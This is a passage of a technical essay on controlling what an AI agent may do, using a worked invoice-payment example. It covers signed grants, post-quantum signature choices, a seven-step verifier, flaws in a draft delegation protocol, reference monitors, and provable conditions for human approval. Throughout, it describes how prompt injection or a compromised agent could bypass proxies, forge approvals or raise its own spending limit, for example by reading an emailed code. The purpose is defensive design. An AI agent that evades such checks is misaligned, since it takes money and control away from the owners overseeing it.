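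The definition deliberately assumes a powerful attacker, which fits agents well. A model may request hundreds of small grants, receive them all and study the signatures. If the scheme meets the definition, this does not help the model produce a valid signature on a grant for 10,000 euros. But the scheme does not protect an owner who is tricked into signing a document, because the definition does not count that as forgery.

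The definition also allows an attacker to make a second valid signature on a document that the owner has already signed. With ECDSA, a widely used scheme, anyone can do this with simple arithmetic. A client that recognised used grants by their signatures would then mistake a used grant for a new one, so it should check the identifier inside the signed text instead.

Ed25519, the scheme that Nelson recommends for new systems, has a 32-byte private key, a 32-byte public key and a 64-byte signature. The signature takes up 86 characters in a grant. Ed25519's designers aimed for a security level of about 128 bits, which means the best known attack would take roughly 2^128 steps. At a billion billion steps per second, the attack would take about ten trillion years. This estimate assumes that nobody finds a faster attack, an assumption that came into doubt in December 2026.

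### When something simpler is enough

A message authentication code (MAC) also detects changes to a document, but it uses one secret key for both jobs:

- code = MAC(secret, document)

The client checks the code by recomputing it with the same secret and comparing the results. The client must therefore hold the secret, so anyone who can check a grant can also create one. An attacker who reads the client's memory can use a MAC secret to issue themselves any permission, but would find only a public key if the client used signatures.

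If a payment goes wrong, a MAC also can't show whether the company or its bank wrote the grant, because both hold the shared secret. With a signature, the bank can show a court a grant that could only have been signed with the company's private key.

MACs are fast and short, and they work well when one party both issues and checks a permission. For example, a website that issues login tokens to its visitors and checks them itself doesn't need a public key.

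Sometimes even a MAC is unnecessary. The invoice company could store the three account numbers and the limits in a database that the agent cannot write to, and have the client look them up before every payment. If the company runs both the database and the client, a signature adds little, because the pinned key must already be stored somewhere safe from the agent, and the limits can usually be protected the same way. The database is also easier to correct. An administrator can lower the limit in one row, but a signed grant stays valid until it expires or every client has been told that the owner cancelled it. If the owner signs a stricter grant on Wednesday, an agent that kept Monday's looser one may still be able to use it.

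Signing a grant becomes worthwhile when it has to pass between machines or organisations. A company with forty machines can give each one the public key once, then send grants through email, shared folders or even the agent itself without anyone being able to alter them undetected. A bank can check its customer's grant without access to the customer's database. A client on a ship can check a grant without a connection, but it cannot find out whether the owner has since cancelled it. The owner can therefore mark a delegation receipt so that clients must refuse it while offline.

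A signed grant is also better evidence of what the owner approved than a database row, because an administrator can edit the row and perhaps the record of the edit. A company that lets an outside vendor's agent spend its money will probably need that evidence, though a small company with one agent and one computer may never need it.

### Choosing an algorithm in December 2026

Nelson's draft supports two elliptic-curve signature schemes, Ed25519 and ECDSA on the P-256 curve. Peter Shor showed in 1994 how a large enough quantum computer could quickly find the private key in such schemes, though nobody is known to have built one.

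A quantum computer would threaten signatures differently from encryption. An attacker can store encrypted messages today and read them once the computer exists. A forged signature is useful only while a client still trusts the key, so breaking the company's key in ten years would not make a long-expired grant valid again. The risk comes from pinned keys that stay in place for years, and from old grants that a company keeps as proof of who approved what.

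ML-DSA is a signature standard from NIST that is meant to resist quantum computers. It relies on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Its keys and signatures are much larger:

| Scheme | Public key | Signature |
|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 | 32 bytes | 64 bytes |
| ML-DSA-44 (lowest security level) | 1,312 bytes | 2,420 bytes |
| ML-DSA-87 (highest security level) | 2,592 bytes | 4,627 bytes |

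A few extra kilobytes matter for a web server that handles millions of connections, but hardly for a client that checks a few payments an hour.

Two announcements made the choice look more confusing than it is. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a new quantum attack on some lattice problems of the type ML-DSA relies on. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the attack needs vastly more computation against NIST's standards than earlier attacks, which were already far from practical. The group expects the attack to improve but recommends continuing the move to post-quantum schemes.

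Two days later the US National Security Agency (NSA) announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in cryptography already in use. The NSA (2026) urged operators of sensitive government systems to switch to post-quantum schemes immediately. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) quotes the technical guidance, in which the NSA asks operators to look for EdDSA, the family that includes Ed25519, and for elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521. Both schemes in Nelson's draft fit that description.

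Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, point out that the guidance does not call these schemes broken. Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, inferred that 256-bit curves such as P-256 and the one behind Ed25519 are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure. The agency's earlier guidance had already specified P-384 and large RSA keys, so the list might have been the same without a new attack.

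On 3 December, NIST (2026) said it was confident in its post-quantum standards and told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their move to them. On the same day Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and unrelated to the lattice research. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reported that Whitehouse declined to name the algorithms and saw no immediate threat. The centre kept its 2030 deadline for the most important systems. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies now plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027, years earlier than intended.

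Later reports support Valsorda's reading. Tangermann (2026), in *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption*, writes that the New York Times reported the weakness is in elliptic-curve cryptography. Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Found Flaw In Weaker Version of Elliptic Curve Cryptography* (2026) adds that an attacker would not need a quantum computer. BagheeraAltered (2026) reports in *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won’t say where* that Google Chrome will stop trusting, on 15 March 2027, P-256 keys from the authorities that vouch for websites.

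A company setting up signed grants now should therefore use ML-DSA, even though nobody has published an attack on Ed25519. Wang's protocol offers ML-DSA-44 as an option, but Nelson's draft needs a new version to support it. If the owner's signing device does not support ML-DSA, Valsorda suggests RSA with 3,072-bit keys or ECDSA on P-384 as a stopgap. The Cryptography Incident Review Group recommends the highest security level an application can support, and encourages combining schemes that rely on different mathematics. If each grant carries a signature from each of two schemes, and the client refuses any grant where either signature is missing or wrong, a forger would have to break both schemes.

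The client should store the name of the signature scheme with the pinned key and ignore any other scheme that a grant names, so that an attacker cannot choose a weaker one. The company also has to delete the old key from every client, because a client that accepts a new ML-DSA key but still trusts the old Ed25519 key is as exposed as it was before. Valsorda notes that systems of this kind are secure only once they no longer trust any vulnerable key.

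## How the client checks a grant before each action

On Wednesday the model proposes to pay the 430-euro invoice to account ACCT-1180. The client already has the signed grant and the owner's pinned public key. Before contacting the bank, it runs seven checks, and it refuses the payment if any check fails or cannot be completed.

1. Has the owner revoked the grant, meaning cancelled it early? The client looks for the grant's identifier on a list of revoked grants. Without this step, an owner who learned on Tuesday that criminals had taken over a supplier's bank account could not stop payments to it before Friday evening.
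2. Does the signature match the pinned key? The client ignores any key that arrives with the grant. Without this step, anyone could write a grant.
3. Is the grant valid now? The client compares the start and end dates with a clock that the agent cannot set. Without this step, a forgotten grant would work for years.
4. Does the grant cover this agent and this kind of action? Without this step, a grant for paying suppliers would also let the agent add a new user to the company's bank account.
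5. Are the details within the limits? The payee must be one of the three accounts, the currency must be euros and the amount must be at most 500. Without this step, permission to make transfers would be permission to send any amount to anyone.
6. Would the running total stay within its limit? The client adds the proposed amount to what it has already recorded as spent. Without this step, the agent could pay 500 euros any number of times.
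7. Is the request new? The client gives each payment request its own number and refuses a number it has already used. Without this step, a copy of a valid request could make the company pay twice.

The order of the checks hardly affects security, because a payment must pass all seven. The client reads the grant's identifier in step 1, before it knows the grant is genuine, but a grant with an altered identifier fails at step 2. Updating the total only after the last step matters more. If the client added 9,800 euros to the total before refusing the transfer, one fraudulent email could use up the whole grant.

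Step 7 catches a repeated request but not a repeated invoice. If a supplier sends the same bill twice and the model proposes paying it twice, the client receives two requests with different numbers.

### Three invoices

By Wednesday morning the client has recorded payments of 1,180 euros under the grant. The next three proposals are all for genuine invoices from the approved suppliers.

| Proposed payment | Total before | Limit per invoice | Total limit | Result | Total after |
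|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wednesday, €430 | €1,180 | 430 ≤ 500 | 1,610 ≤ 2,000 | allowed | €1,610 |
| Thursday, €620 | €1,610 | 620 > 500 | not reached | refused | €1,610 |
| Friday, €460 | €1,610 | 460 ≤ 500 | 2,070 > 2,000 | refused | €1,610 |

The owner might well have agreed to Thursday's payment, but the client doesn't have to guess. On Friday 390 euros remain, so the client would allow a part payment of that amount. The model or the owner would have to find out whether the supplier would accept it.

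The client can let spending exceed the limit when two payments overlap. Suppose that on Thursday the model proposes payments of 300 and 350 euros at the same moment. Either one alone would fit under the limit, bringing the total to 1,910 or 1,960 euros. If the client checks both before recording either, it allows both, and the total reaches 2,260 euros. The client therefore has to check the total and reserve the money in a single step that no other payment can interrupt.

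The client also needs a rule for when the bank does not reply, since the money may or may not have moved. *Agenra* (2026), which presents a language for writing agents' permissions and a program that enforces them, counts an attempt against the limit once the program has admitted it, even if the outcome is unknown. This can waste part of the allowance, but the opposite rule would let the agent overspend whenever a connection failed just after the bank accepted a payment. The formal results in *Agenra* assume one call at a time, so they don't cover the two overlapping payments.

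### Limits on what the model fills in

A client that only keeps a list of permitted tools stops at step 4. This is not enough because, as *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) points out, the model also fills in the call's arguments, such as the payee and the amount, and text from outsiders can influence them.

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) demonstrates the problem with a simulated payment system. An existing agent framework carried out an unauthorised payout because nothing compared the payout's details with a policy. A program called SCOPE-GATE, which checks every argument value, refused the same call. None of the 48 attempted bypasses in its test suite succeeded.

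One of the demonstration's tests covers an amount that isn't a number. Many programming languages represent this with a special value called NaN, and any test of whether NaN is greater or smaller than a number returns false. A client with the rule "refuse if the amount is greater than 500" would therefore let NaN through. The rule "allow only if the amount is at most 500" refuses it, as SCOPE-GATE does. Negative amounts cause a similar problem, because a transfer of minus 400 euros is below the limit and would reduce the running total. The invoice client should accept only positive whole numbers of cents.

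A correct check can still use wrong data. *Agenra* mentions a compromised directory that returns the wrong address even though the checking program follows its lookup rule. The invoice company avoids this problem by listing account numbers in the grant, so the client does not have to look them up.

### The fifteen checks in the Delegation Receipt Protocol

Nelson's draft sets out a longer procedure. Seven of its checks normally apply to every action, and the other eight apply only in some situations.

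| Check | The verifier refuses if | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | someone with the authority to do so has revoked the receipt | always, except offline |
| 2 | the signature does not match the public key in the receipt | always |
| 3 | the receipt has expired or is not yet valid | always |
| 4 | the scope does not allow the action, or denies it | always |
| 5 | the action matches a prohibition | always |
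| 6 | a program differs from the one the owner approved | when the agent runs a program |
| 7 | the operator's instructions have changed | always |
| 8 | the model has changed | if the receipt identifies the model |
| 9 | the session looks too risky | if the client keeps a risk record |
| 10 | the same receipt has already appeared in this session | always |
| 11 | the available tools have changed | if the receipt contains their hash |
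| 12 | a tool's output differs from the expected output | if the receipt contains its hash |
| 13 | the instruction came from an unlisted source | if the receipt lists sources |
| 14 | a receipt passed to another agent exceeds its parent | for passed-on receipts |
| 15 | the owner's own roles or rights have changed | if the receipt records them and sets this rule |

The list contains nothing like steps 5 and 6. A schema in the draft's appendix lets a scope entry include limits on arguments, but none of the checks uses those limits or keeps a running total. A client that ran only these fifteen checks would allow the 9,800-euro transfer as long as the receipt permitted transfers.

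Some of the checks also behave oddly if a programmer follows the pseudocode literally. Check 4 looks up only the operation and ignores the resource named in each scope entry, so an agent with permission to read email might also be able to read payroll files. Check 10 would limit the invoice agent to one payment per session, because the second payment uses the same receipt, though elsewhere Nelson describes this check as blocking only simultaneous use. An old receipt still passes check 10 if someone presents it in a new session.

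Check 9 relies on a trust score that starts at 100. With the draft's default settings, each detected prompt injection subtracts 0.8, and the client suspends the session when the score falls below 10. That takes 113 detections, although a separate risk score can stop an individual action much sooner.

Nelson calls check 13 the main defence against prompt injection. It works only if something records where the instruction behind an action came from. Ordinary code can rarely tell which sentence led a model to propose a transfer, and if the model supplies the source label, a stranger's email can influence that label. The pseudocode also skips the check when an action has no source label. A missing label should count as a failure whenever the receipt lists trusted sources.

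The draft requires "the Agent" to perform the checks, and defines the agent as the AI system that acts for the user. An agent consists of a model and a client, and only the client can perform the checks, because a model could misread a date, get the signature arithmetic wrong or accept an email's claim that all fifteen have passed. The wording is probably loose, since Nelson's own design has a separate software component for this, but a developer who put the list of checks into the model's instructions would seem to be following the draft.

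### Whose key made the signature

Check 2 has a more serious fault. It tests the signature against the public key in the receipt, so the result can be trusted only if that key belongs to the owner.

None of the fifteen checks establishes that the key belongs to the user. The draft calls it "the User's public key", and its security argument depends on that being true. The public log stores a hash of the submitter's key, but no check compares it with a key the client already knows. Nelson also recommends publishing key changes to the log, but no check reads those entries.

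A receipt signed by a stranger therefore passes check 2 if it carries the stranger's own public key. The check uses the public key in the receipt, so it shows only that the signer held the matching private key.

*JSON Web Signature (JWS)* (Jones et al., 2015), the standard for signing JSON documents, warns that unless the recipient authenticates a key's origin, "it is unknown what party signed the message." Versions of Cisco's node-jose library before 0.11.0 failed to do this, according to *CVE-2018-0114* in NVD, the US government's database of software flaws. They trusted a public key embedded in a token, so an attacker could replace both the signature and the key, and the library would accept the forged token.

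Pinning the owner's key fixes this. The client can then ignore the key in the receipt, or refuse the receipt when the two keys differ. A client built from Nelson's draft needs one extra comparison before check 2.

The owner should install the pinned key when setting up the client, because an agent that could install the first key could choose whose grants the client accepts. If the key arrives over a network, the owner can compare its hash with the one shown on the signing device.

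### Mandato

*Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) describes a system that includes the argument limits and running totals missing from Nelson's checks. Its name is the Italian legal term for a contract under which one person acts for another. Racioppi calls the signed document a mandate, and it has eight parts:

- M = (id, P, A, Σ, Γ, V, D, σ_P)

The mandate contains an identifier, the owner P, the agent A, the scope Σ, conditions Γ such as the time of day, the validity period V, the rules D for passing the mandate on, and the owner's signature σ_P over all the other parts. The owner's identity must be verifiable, for example through a certificate under the EU's rules on electronic signatures. This links the key to its owner, which Nelson's checks do not do.

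The scope is a set of entries. Racioppi calls each entry a grant, although it is only one permission within the signed document:

- g = (τ, Π, κ, q)

Here τ is the tool, Π is a set of limits on its arguments, κ is the level of human oversight and q is an optional quota. The invoice company would need one entry, with "bank.transfer" as the tool, the three payees, the currency and a range of 1 to 50,000 cents as the limits, and a quota of 200,000 cents. The oversight level can be "auto", "confirm" or "forbid". With "auto", a payment within the limits goes ahead without a human decision.

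The language for writing limits is closed, so an owner can use only a few fixed kinds of test. An argument may have to equal a value, belong to a list, fall within a numerical range, begin with certain characters, or be present or absent. The verifier can evaluate each test quickly and explain the result in one line. Like Nelson's ban on natural language, the closed language rules out vague limits, and the verifier refuses a call if it finds a limit written any other way. But a rule that every invoice must match an earlier purchase order would be hard to express unless another program did the matching first.

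For each tool call, a decision function gives one of three results:

- Permit, if an admissible entry has the level "auto".
- Escalate, if an admissible entry has the level "confirm".
- Deny, in every other case.

An entry is admissible if the signatures are valid, the call falls within the validity period and meets the conditions, the tool matches, the arguments are within every limit, and the quota is not used up. When the result is "escalate", the system holds the call and shows it to a person, along with the entry that required confirmation.

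Two points in this definition could cause trouble. First, an entry marked "forbid" does not override one marked "auto". If the company allowed transfers to all suppliers and added an entry forbidding one of them, the function as written would still permit payments to that supplier. In Nelson's scope lists, a denial takes precedence. Second, the quota test has to include the amount of the proposed payment. On Friday, 390 of the 2,000 euros remain, so a test that checked only whether the quota was exhausted would allow the 460-euro payment.

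The only model output the client uses in its decision is the proposed call, and the same call with the same mandate, time and records always produces the same result.

The verifier runs in a proxy, a program between the agent and the tool servers it uses. The agent connects to the proxy as if it were a tool server, and the proxy passes permitted calls on to the real one. The real servers accept connections only from the proxy, which proves its identity with a cryptographic certificate, so the agent cannot bypass the verifier by contacting them directly.

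Racioppi reports no test results because the system is still being built, but it does set targets. For example, the proxy should add no more than 5% of a tool's median running time in 95% of automatically decided calls. The log should contain every call that reaches a server, even when the researchers deliberately make parts of the system fail. Racioppi also plans to measure how often people abandon confirmation requests, and how many of the limits that real organisations want can be written in the closed language. The last is probably the biggest uncertainty, since owners whose rules can't be written in the language may grant wider permissions instead.

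### Where the check should run

The idea of one component that decides every request is much older than AI agents. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported on a problem of the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Some of them might write hostile programs. Anderson's panel recommended a reference monitor, a mechanism that compares every attempt to use a program, a file or a device with a list of what the user may do. It has to meet three conditions:

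- Nobody can tamper with it. Otherwise, whoever alters it decides what it allows.
- Every request goes through it. A program that can skip the monitor becomes part of the security system, and needs the same scrutiny.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise, nobody can know that it works in every case.

Anderson applied the conditions to GCOS III, an operating system of the time. Most of it ran with memory checks switched off, and with its supporting software it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely. The program that runs an agent today can have the same problem, so its verifier should be a short, separate piece of code. The seven steps for the invoice company need little more than a signature library, a few comparisons and a small database. Nelson's fifteen checks also need a risk score and ways to measure the model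 and its tools.

*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) reports a trial of such a monitor with a file-management agent. The monitor rejected all 750 forged, altered, replayed or unsigned records, and no file outside the permitted scope was deleted in 1,350 trials. The paper rightly treats these results as a sign that the code was correct, since fixed rules give the same answer every time. In 31 of 42 other trials, the agent was still led to delete files it had permission to delete.

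The verifier can run in the client, in a proxy or at the service. In the client, it can check every tool call, including those that never leave the machine, such as deleting a local file. But the agent's tools run there too, and if one of them can run arbitrary programs, the agent may be able to change the verifier or find a bank password and use it directly. Nelson acknowledges that a compromised client could request a decision from the verifier and then ignore it. To prevent this, the draft proposes running the agent in protected hardware and having the core of the operating system check a signed token whenever the agent opens a file, makes a connection or starts a program. Nelson's prototype so far only simulates the hardware.

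A proxy on another machine is harder for the agent to alter, and it can hold the bank password so that the agent never has it. But Munoz (2026) points out in *A SCITT Profile for Pre-Execution AI Action Authorization Records* that a proxy can stop only the requests that pass through it. An old password in a settings file may let the agent bypass the proxy. A proxy also cannot prevent the agent from deleting a file on the agent's own machine.

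If the bank checks the grant and refuses every request without one, the route a request takes does not matter. The bank can also keep one total for all the company's machines. If two clients shared a grant and each kept its own records, they could together pay 4,000 euros under a limit of 2,000. But the bank sees only its own transfers, and it has to support the grant format. Until it does, the invoice company's safest arrangement is probably a proxy that holds the only bank password, with a second check in the client for local actions.

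### Between approval and action

When a person has to confirm an action, some time passes before the client carries it out. Suppose the owner approves Thursday's 620-euro payment to ACCT-2257. If the client records only that the owner approved a bank transfer, the model could then submit a different amount or account, and the client would make the transfer because of the earlier approval.

Programmers call this kind of fault a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. It also occurs when an agent checks a file or web page, then acts on its old copy after the original has changed. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes this problem and cites a study that found it in ten open-source browser agents. *Mind the Gap* (2025), the first study devoted to this gap in agents, includes a countermeasure in which a model rewrites the user's request so that the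 agent confirms the current state immediately before acting. This may help, but only if the agent follows the rewritten request.

Ordinary code can ensure that the command a user approves is the one that runs. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* explains how the program, which lets agents run commands on their users' computers, does this for commands sent to a connected machine. Before asking for approval, OpenClaw stores a plan containing the exact command, the folder in which to run it, and the agent and session that requested it. After the user approves, OpenClaw runs the stored plan, but rejects the run if the caller has changed any of these details in the meantime.

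The command can stay the same while its effect changes, for example if someone edits the script it runs. OpenClaw therefore also tries to tie the approval to the script file, and refuses to run the file if it has changed. If OpenClaw cannot identify exactly one file, it does not issue the approval. This protection is incomplete because a script can load other files that OpenClaw does not track.

OpenClaw keeps its approvals in a local file without an owner's signature. Its documentation describes them as a way to reduce accidents and warns that they are not a security boundary between users. An agent that could edit the file could give itself more approvals, as with any unsigned settings file.

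A client can store a hash of the plan instead of the whole plan. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) ties each confirmation to a hash of the complete tool call, so changing any argument invalidates the confirmation. Munoz uses the same method in a proxy, which refuses to send a request if its hash differs from that of the approved request.

The hash does not show whether an approval is new. Munoz leaves details that vary between attempts, such as timestamps and request numbers, out of the hash, so two payments of 620 euros to the same account can have the same hash. Each approval therefore needs its own number, which the client marks as used when it sends the payment. Munoz's software also copies the approved hash into the later record of what it sent, without hashing the request again. An auditor who has only the approval record and this later record cannot confirm that the request sent was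 the one approved.

### When the client cannot complete a check

Revoking a grant doesn't change the copy on the client's disk, so the client detects the revocation only when it next fetches the list of revoked grants. Nelson recommends doing this every 60 seconds for agents that work in real time and every five minutes for batch jobs. By default, a client may rely on a stored list for up to an hour.

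If the owner revokes the invoice grant at 10:00, a client that accepts revocation lists up to an hour old might continue paying until almost 11:00. This could cost at most 390 euros on Friday, when only that much of the grant remains, but it could have cost the full 2,000 on Monday morning. To reduce this risk, the owner can sign grants with lower totals or earlier expiry times, or require a fresh revocation list before each payment.

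Revocation can also fail if the owner loses their key, because Nelson requires the owner to sign a revocation with the key that signed the original receipt. The draft also lets the operator revoke receipts, but the owner may not trust the operator to do so. Deleting the pinned key from every client stops the grant without the private key, but it also stops every other grant signed with that key.

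If the client cannot fetch the list of revoked grants, it should fail closed, which means refusing an action whenever it cannot complete a check. If it assumed instead that the owner had revoked nothing, anyone able to interrupt its connection could keep a cancelled grant in use. Racioppi's proxy fails closed once its list is older than a set limit. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) calls the underlying principle fail-safe defaults: a system allows only what someone has expressly permitted.

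Nelson's draft is less consistent. One passage requires clients to refuse every action when they cannot tell whether a receipt is still valid, even if the operator tells them to continue. Another lets clients skip the revocation check in an offline mode, unless the receipt forbids it. For payments, the stricter rule is better.

If the client fails closed, an outage at the server that publishes the list would stop the company's payments, and an attacker could cause such an outage. A late payment is usually cheaper than a fraudulent transfer, but stopping an agent that runs a cooling system could be more dangerous than letting it continue. The owner can sign a narrow grant in advance for the few actions that must continue offline.

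The same rule applies to ordinary software errors. By default, OpenClaw refuses a command that needs approval if it cannot reach anyone to ask, although users can change this setting to allow everything. The invoice client should start each check with the answer "refuse" and change it to "allow" only after all seven steps have passed. Then if the verifier crashes at step 5, the payment does not go out.

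## How the owner grants more, and whether the model may ask

On Thursday the client blocked payment of a genuine 620-euro invoice because the limit per invoice is 500 euros. When the owner lands and learns of this, they may well want to pay it. They can sign an approval for this one payment to ACCT-2257, which leaves the 500-euro limit in place for every other invoice. Or they can sign a new grant with a limit of 700 euros, which also lets the agent pay later invoices up to that amount. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) calls both an "approval", which it defines as an explicit confirmation that permits a sensitive operation or expands a grant.

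The single approval is safer, since a fraudulent invoice on Friday would still be subject to the old limit. The approval must also make an exception to the total limit, because the agent has already spent 1,610 euros and another 620 would bring the total to 2,230. Both options give the agent elevated trust, meaning more permission than it has now, and both need the owner's key.

### Raising a permission step by step

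*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) describes how an owner could do this with a passkey. A passkey is a key pair that a phone or security key uses to log in to one website. The website sends a random value called a challenge, and the device signs it after the user touches a sensor or enters a PIN.

The design adds a program called the authenticator to the client. It runs separately from the model and the tools, and it keeps its keys in secure hardware, a chip that signs with a key but never releases it. The design uses four kinds of key:

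| Key | Where it is | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's key | the owner's passkey device | signing grants and approvals |
| Authenticator's key | secure hardware | identifying the authenticator |
| Agent's key, one per service | secure hardware | signing requests to that service |
| Evidence key | secure hardware | signing the record of what the agent did |

To let the invoice agent use the bank, the owner and the client go through these steps:

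1. The client asks the bank to register the agent, and the bank replies with a one-time number.
2. The authenticator creates a key pair that works only with this bank. It also produces an attestation, which is signed evidence that the private key is in secure hardware.
3. The authenticator shows the owner a draft grant in plain language. Ganesan calls the grant a mandate.
4. The owner signs it with their passkey. The challenge is the hash of the mandate, so the signature covers its exact terms.
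5. The bank checks the attestation, the mandate and the owner's signature, then stores the agent's public key.

Existing passkeys can already do step 4, because they sign whatever challenge they receive.

The mandate names the agent's key, the services and actions it may use, and an expiry date. It also lists actions that need a fresh approval each time. The invoice company could permit payments of up to 500 euros outright and require approval for each larger payment, up to 1,000 euros.

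When the model proposes the 620-euro payment, the authenticator finds it on this list and sends a summary to the owner's phone. The owner's passkey then signs the hash of a record that contains the payment, the bank's address, a new challenge from the bank, the hash of the mandate and a counter. The authenticator signs the same record with the agent's key and sends both signatures to the bank.

The approval covers only this payment, and nobody can replay it, because the bank accepts each challenge only once and expects the counter to rise every time. If the counter has not risen, the bank assumes someone has cloned the agent's key and revokes the key. If every check passes, the bank issues a short-lived access token that works only with the agent's key. The bank should limit this token to the approved payment, or the agent could use it for other payments until the token expires.

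A payment of 1,500 euros would fail even with the owner's fresh approval, because the bank also checks that the mandate permits the action. The owner would have to sign a new mandate.

The client takes the bank's address in the signed record from the open encrypted connection. The model can propose an action but cannot choose this address. If the model believes an email saying that the bank has moved to a new website, the authenticator still cannot log in there because it has no key for that website. A signature made for any other site would be useless at the bank because it contains the wrong address.

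Ganesan considers four attackers:

- Someone who controls text that the model reads can make the agent request actions. They cannot obtain a key or use a service the owner has not approved, but they can misuse anything the mandate permits.
- Malicious code on the same computer, running under the same user account, cannot copy keys out of the hardware. It could ask the authenticator to sign something, so the authenticator signs only for programs it started itself. This check is weaker than the others because most desktop operating systems cannot prove which program made a request.
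- Someone who runs a hostile server can record the agent's signatures but cannot reuse them elsewhere.
- Someone who has altered the software on a cloud machine does not receive the keys, because the hardware releases them only to the expected software.

The analysis excludes attackers with administrator rights on the owner's computer, physical attacks on the chip, a compromised company sign-in system, and an owner who knowingly approves something harmful. The first exclusion matters in practice because some owners give their agents administrator rights so the agents can install software.

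Ganesan has not yet built a full version of the design and reports no measurements. The security argument is informal, and a formal analysis is still to come.

### Where to keep the owner's key

Ganesan recommends a passkey that stays on one device. Many phones and browsers copy passkeys to a person's other devices through a cloud account, and one of those devices may be running the agent. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, point out that a passkey on the agent's machine is not independent of the agent. In their view, an approval protects an action only if someone who takes over the agent cannot produce the approval, and the approval commits to exactly the action that the client carries out.

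Few agents meet this standard today. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten programs and libraries for running agents and judged that none produces an approval record an outsider could verify. The programs usually store an approval as an unsigned yes or no in the agent's own saved state.

The company must control who enrols the first passkey, just as it controls who installs the pinned key. Kodathala and colleagues require a one-time enrolment code, sent to the owner through a channel the agent cannot use.

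A backup of the private key protects the owner against losing it but is another copy that a thief could steal. The company could instead enrol a second device with its own key and keep that device in a safe. If the owner loses the first device, they can use the second to sign new grants while they remove the lost key from every client.

### Approving with a hardware key

IBM, Auth0 and Yubico sell products that together send an approval request to a person and record the answer. Kaul, a partner at IBM Consulting, describes how they work in a post written jointly with Yubico. When an IBM agent proposes an action, a policy engine decides whether a person must approve it. If so, Auth0's software sends a request such as "Approve $500,000 transfer to Vendor X" directly to the person responsible. The request travels separately from the agent's own session, using a standard called Client-Initiated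 Backchannel Authentication. For the riskiest actions, the person must also touch a YubiKey, Yubico's small hardware key.

The separate route keeps the agent from answering the request itself, as long as the agent has no access to the device that receives the request. Software also cannot perform the touch. But neither the route nor the touch determines what the YubiKey signs. With an ordinary passkey, the YubiKey signs its own status data together with a hash of data that includes the challenge. The signature covers the payment only if whoever created the challenge included the payment's hash in it, as in Ganesan's design.

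Yubico (2026) released firmware version 5.8 on 21 July with a preview of a more direct method. According to Yubico's *Signing Extension Preview*, the security key signs exactly the bytes it receives, with one touch per signature, and the private key never leaves the device. The owner's software could send the security key the hash of a grant, and any client with an ordinary signature library could check the result. Checking an ordinary passkey signature requires special software because of the extra data around the challenge.

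The invoice company should not use this feature yet, because Yubico warns developers not to use the preview in production and says its details will change. The preview also signs only with ECDSA on the P-256 curve, one of the schemes that the NSA asked operators to replace in December 2026. Yubico says future firmware may offer other algorithms.

### Why approval needs a trusted device

A YubiKey has no screen, so its user needs another device to show what they are approving. In *I-HITL*, Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026) prove when such an arrangement can work. The name stands for "inalienable human-in-the-loop", an approval step that the agent cannot take over.

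Their model has three parties: a human, a service that carries out approved actions, and a platform, which is the computer the human uses to reach the service. It assumes the worst case, in which the agent fully controls the platform. An approval protocol then has three parts:

- Enroll: the parties set up the system, and the service obtains a verification key.
- Approve(m): the parties exchange messages about an action m, and the service obtains a proof if the human agrees.
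- Verify(key, m, proof) = yes or no.

A useful protocol needs two properties, completeness and approval-binding. Completeness means that when everyone follows the protocol and the human approves an action, the service receives a proof that passes the check. Approval-binding means that, whatever the agent does, it cannot produce a passing proof for an action unless the human saw and approved a request for that action. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a service could accept everything to be complete or reject everything to be approval-binding.

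Breckenridge and colleagues prove that no protocol has both properties if the human, the platform and the service are the only parties. In the proof, the agent runs a simulated human on the platform and passes it every message meant for the real human. The simulated human then approves the payment. It can imitate the real human perfectly because the real human starts with no secrets and learns everything through the platform. The service therefore receives the same messages as in a genuine approval, and a complete protocol has to accept them even though the real human has seen nothing.

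Spending limits on real products can fail for this reason. Circle, which offers cryptocurrency wallets for agents, emails the owner a one-time code before it changes a wallet's spending limit. An agent that can read the owner's email can use the code to raise its own limit. Breckenridge and colleagues tested ten frontier models and found that planted text could lead agents built on many of them to bypass approval steps. Circle now warns customers not to give agents unrestricted access to their email, but this relies on every customer following the advice. A better fix is to require approval on a device the agent cannot control.

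A password would not change the result much, because the agent would learn it as soon as the owner typed it into the platform, even if the owner and the bank had agreed on it in person at a branch.

Breckenridge and colleagues then add a trusted device that can keep secrets and create signatures. What matters is how it communicates with the human and the service. A channel is confidential if the agent cannot read its messages, and authentic if the agent cannot forge or alter them. With H for the human, S for the service and T for the trusted device, a protocol with both properties exists exactly when:

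- (T→H is confidential or H→T is authentic) and (S→T is confidential or T→S is authentic)

The device must be able to show the human something the agent cannot read, or receive something from the human that the agent cannot forge. Likewise, the service must be able to send the device a message the agent cannot read, or receive one from the device that the agent cannot forge.

If the condition between the human and the device fails, the agent can read everything the device shows and fake every answer, so it can again simulate the human. If the condition between the device and the service fails, the agent can simulate the device and enrol its own key.

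Breckenridge and colleagues prove that the conditions are also sufficient by constructing a protocol for each case. If the device has an authentic channel from the human, the human uses it to tell the device which action they approve, and the device signs that action. If the device has only a private screen, it shows the action and a fresh code, and the human types the code into the platform. The agent then sees the code, but the device accepts it only for that action.

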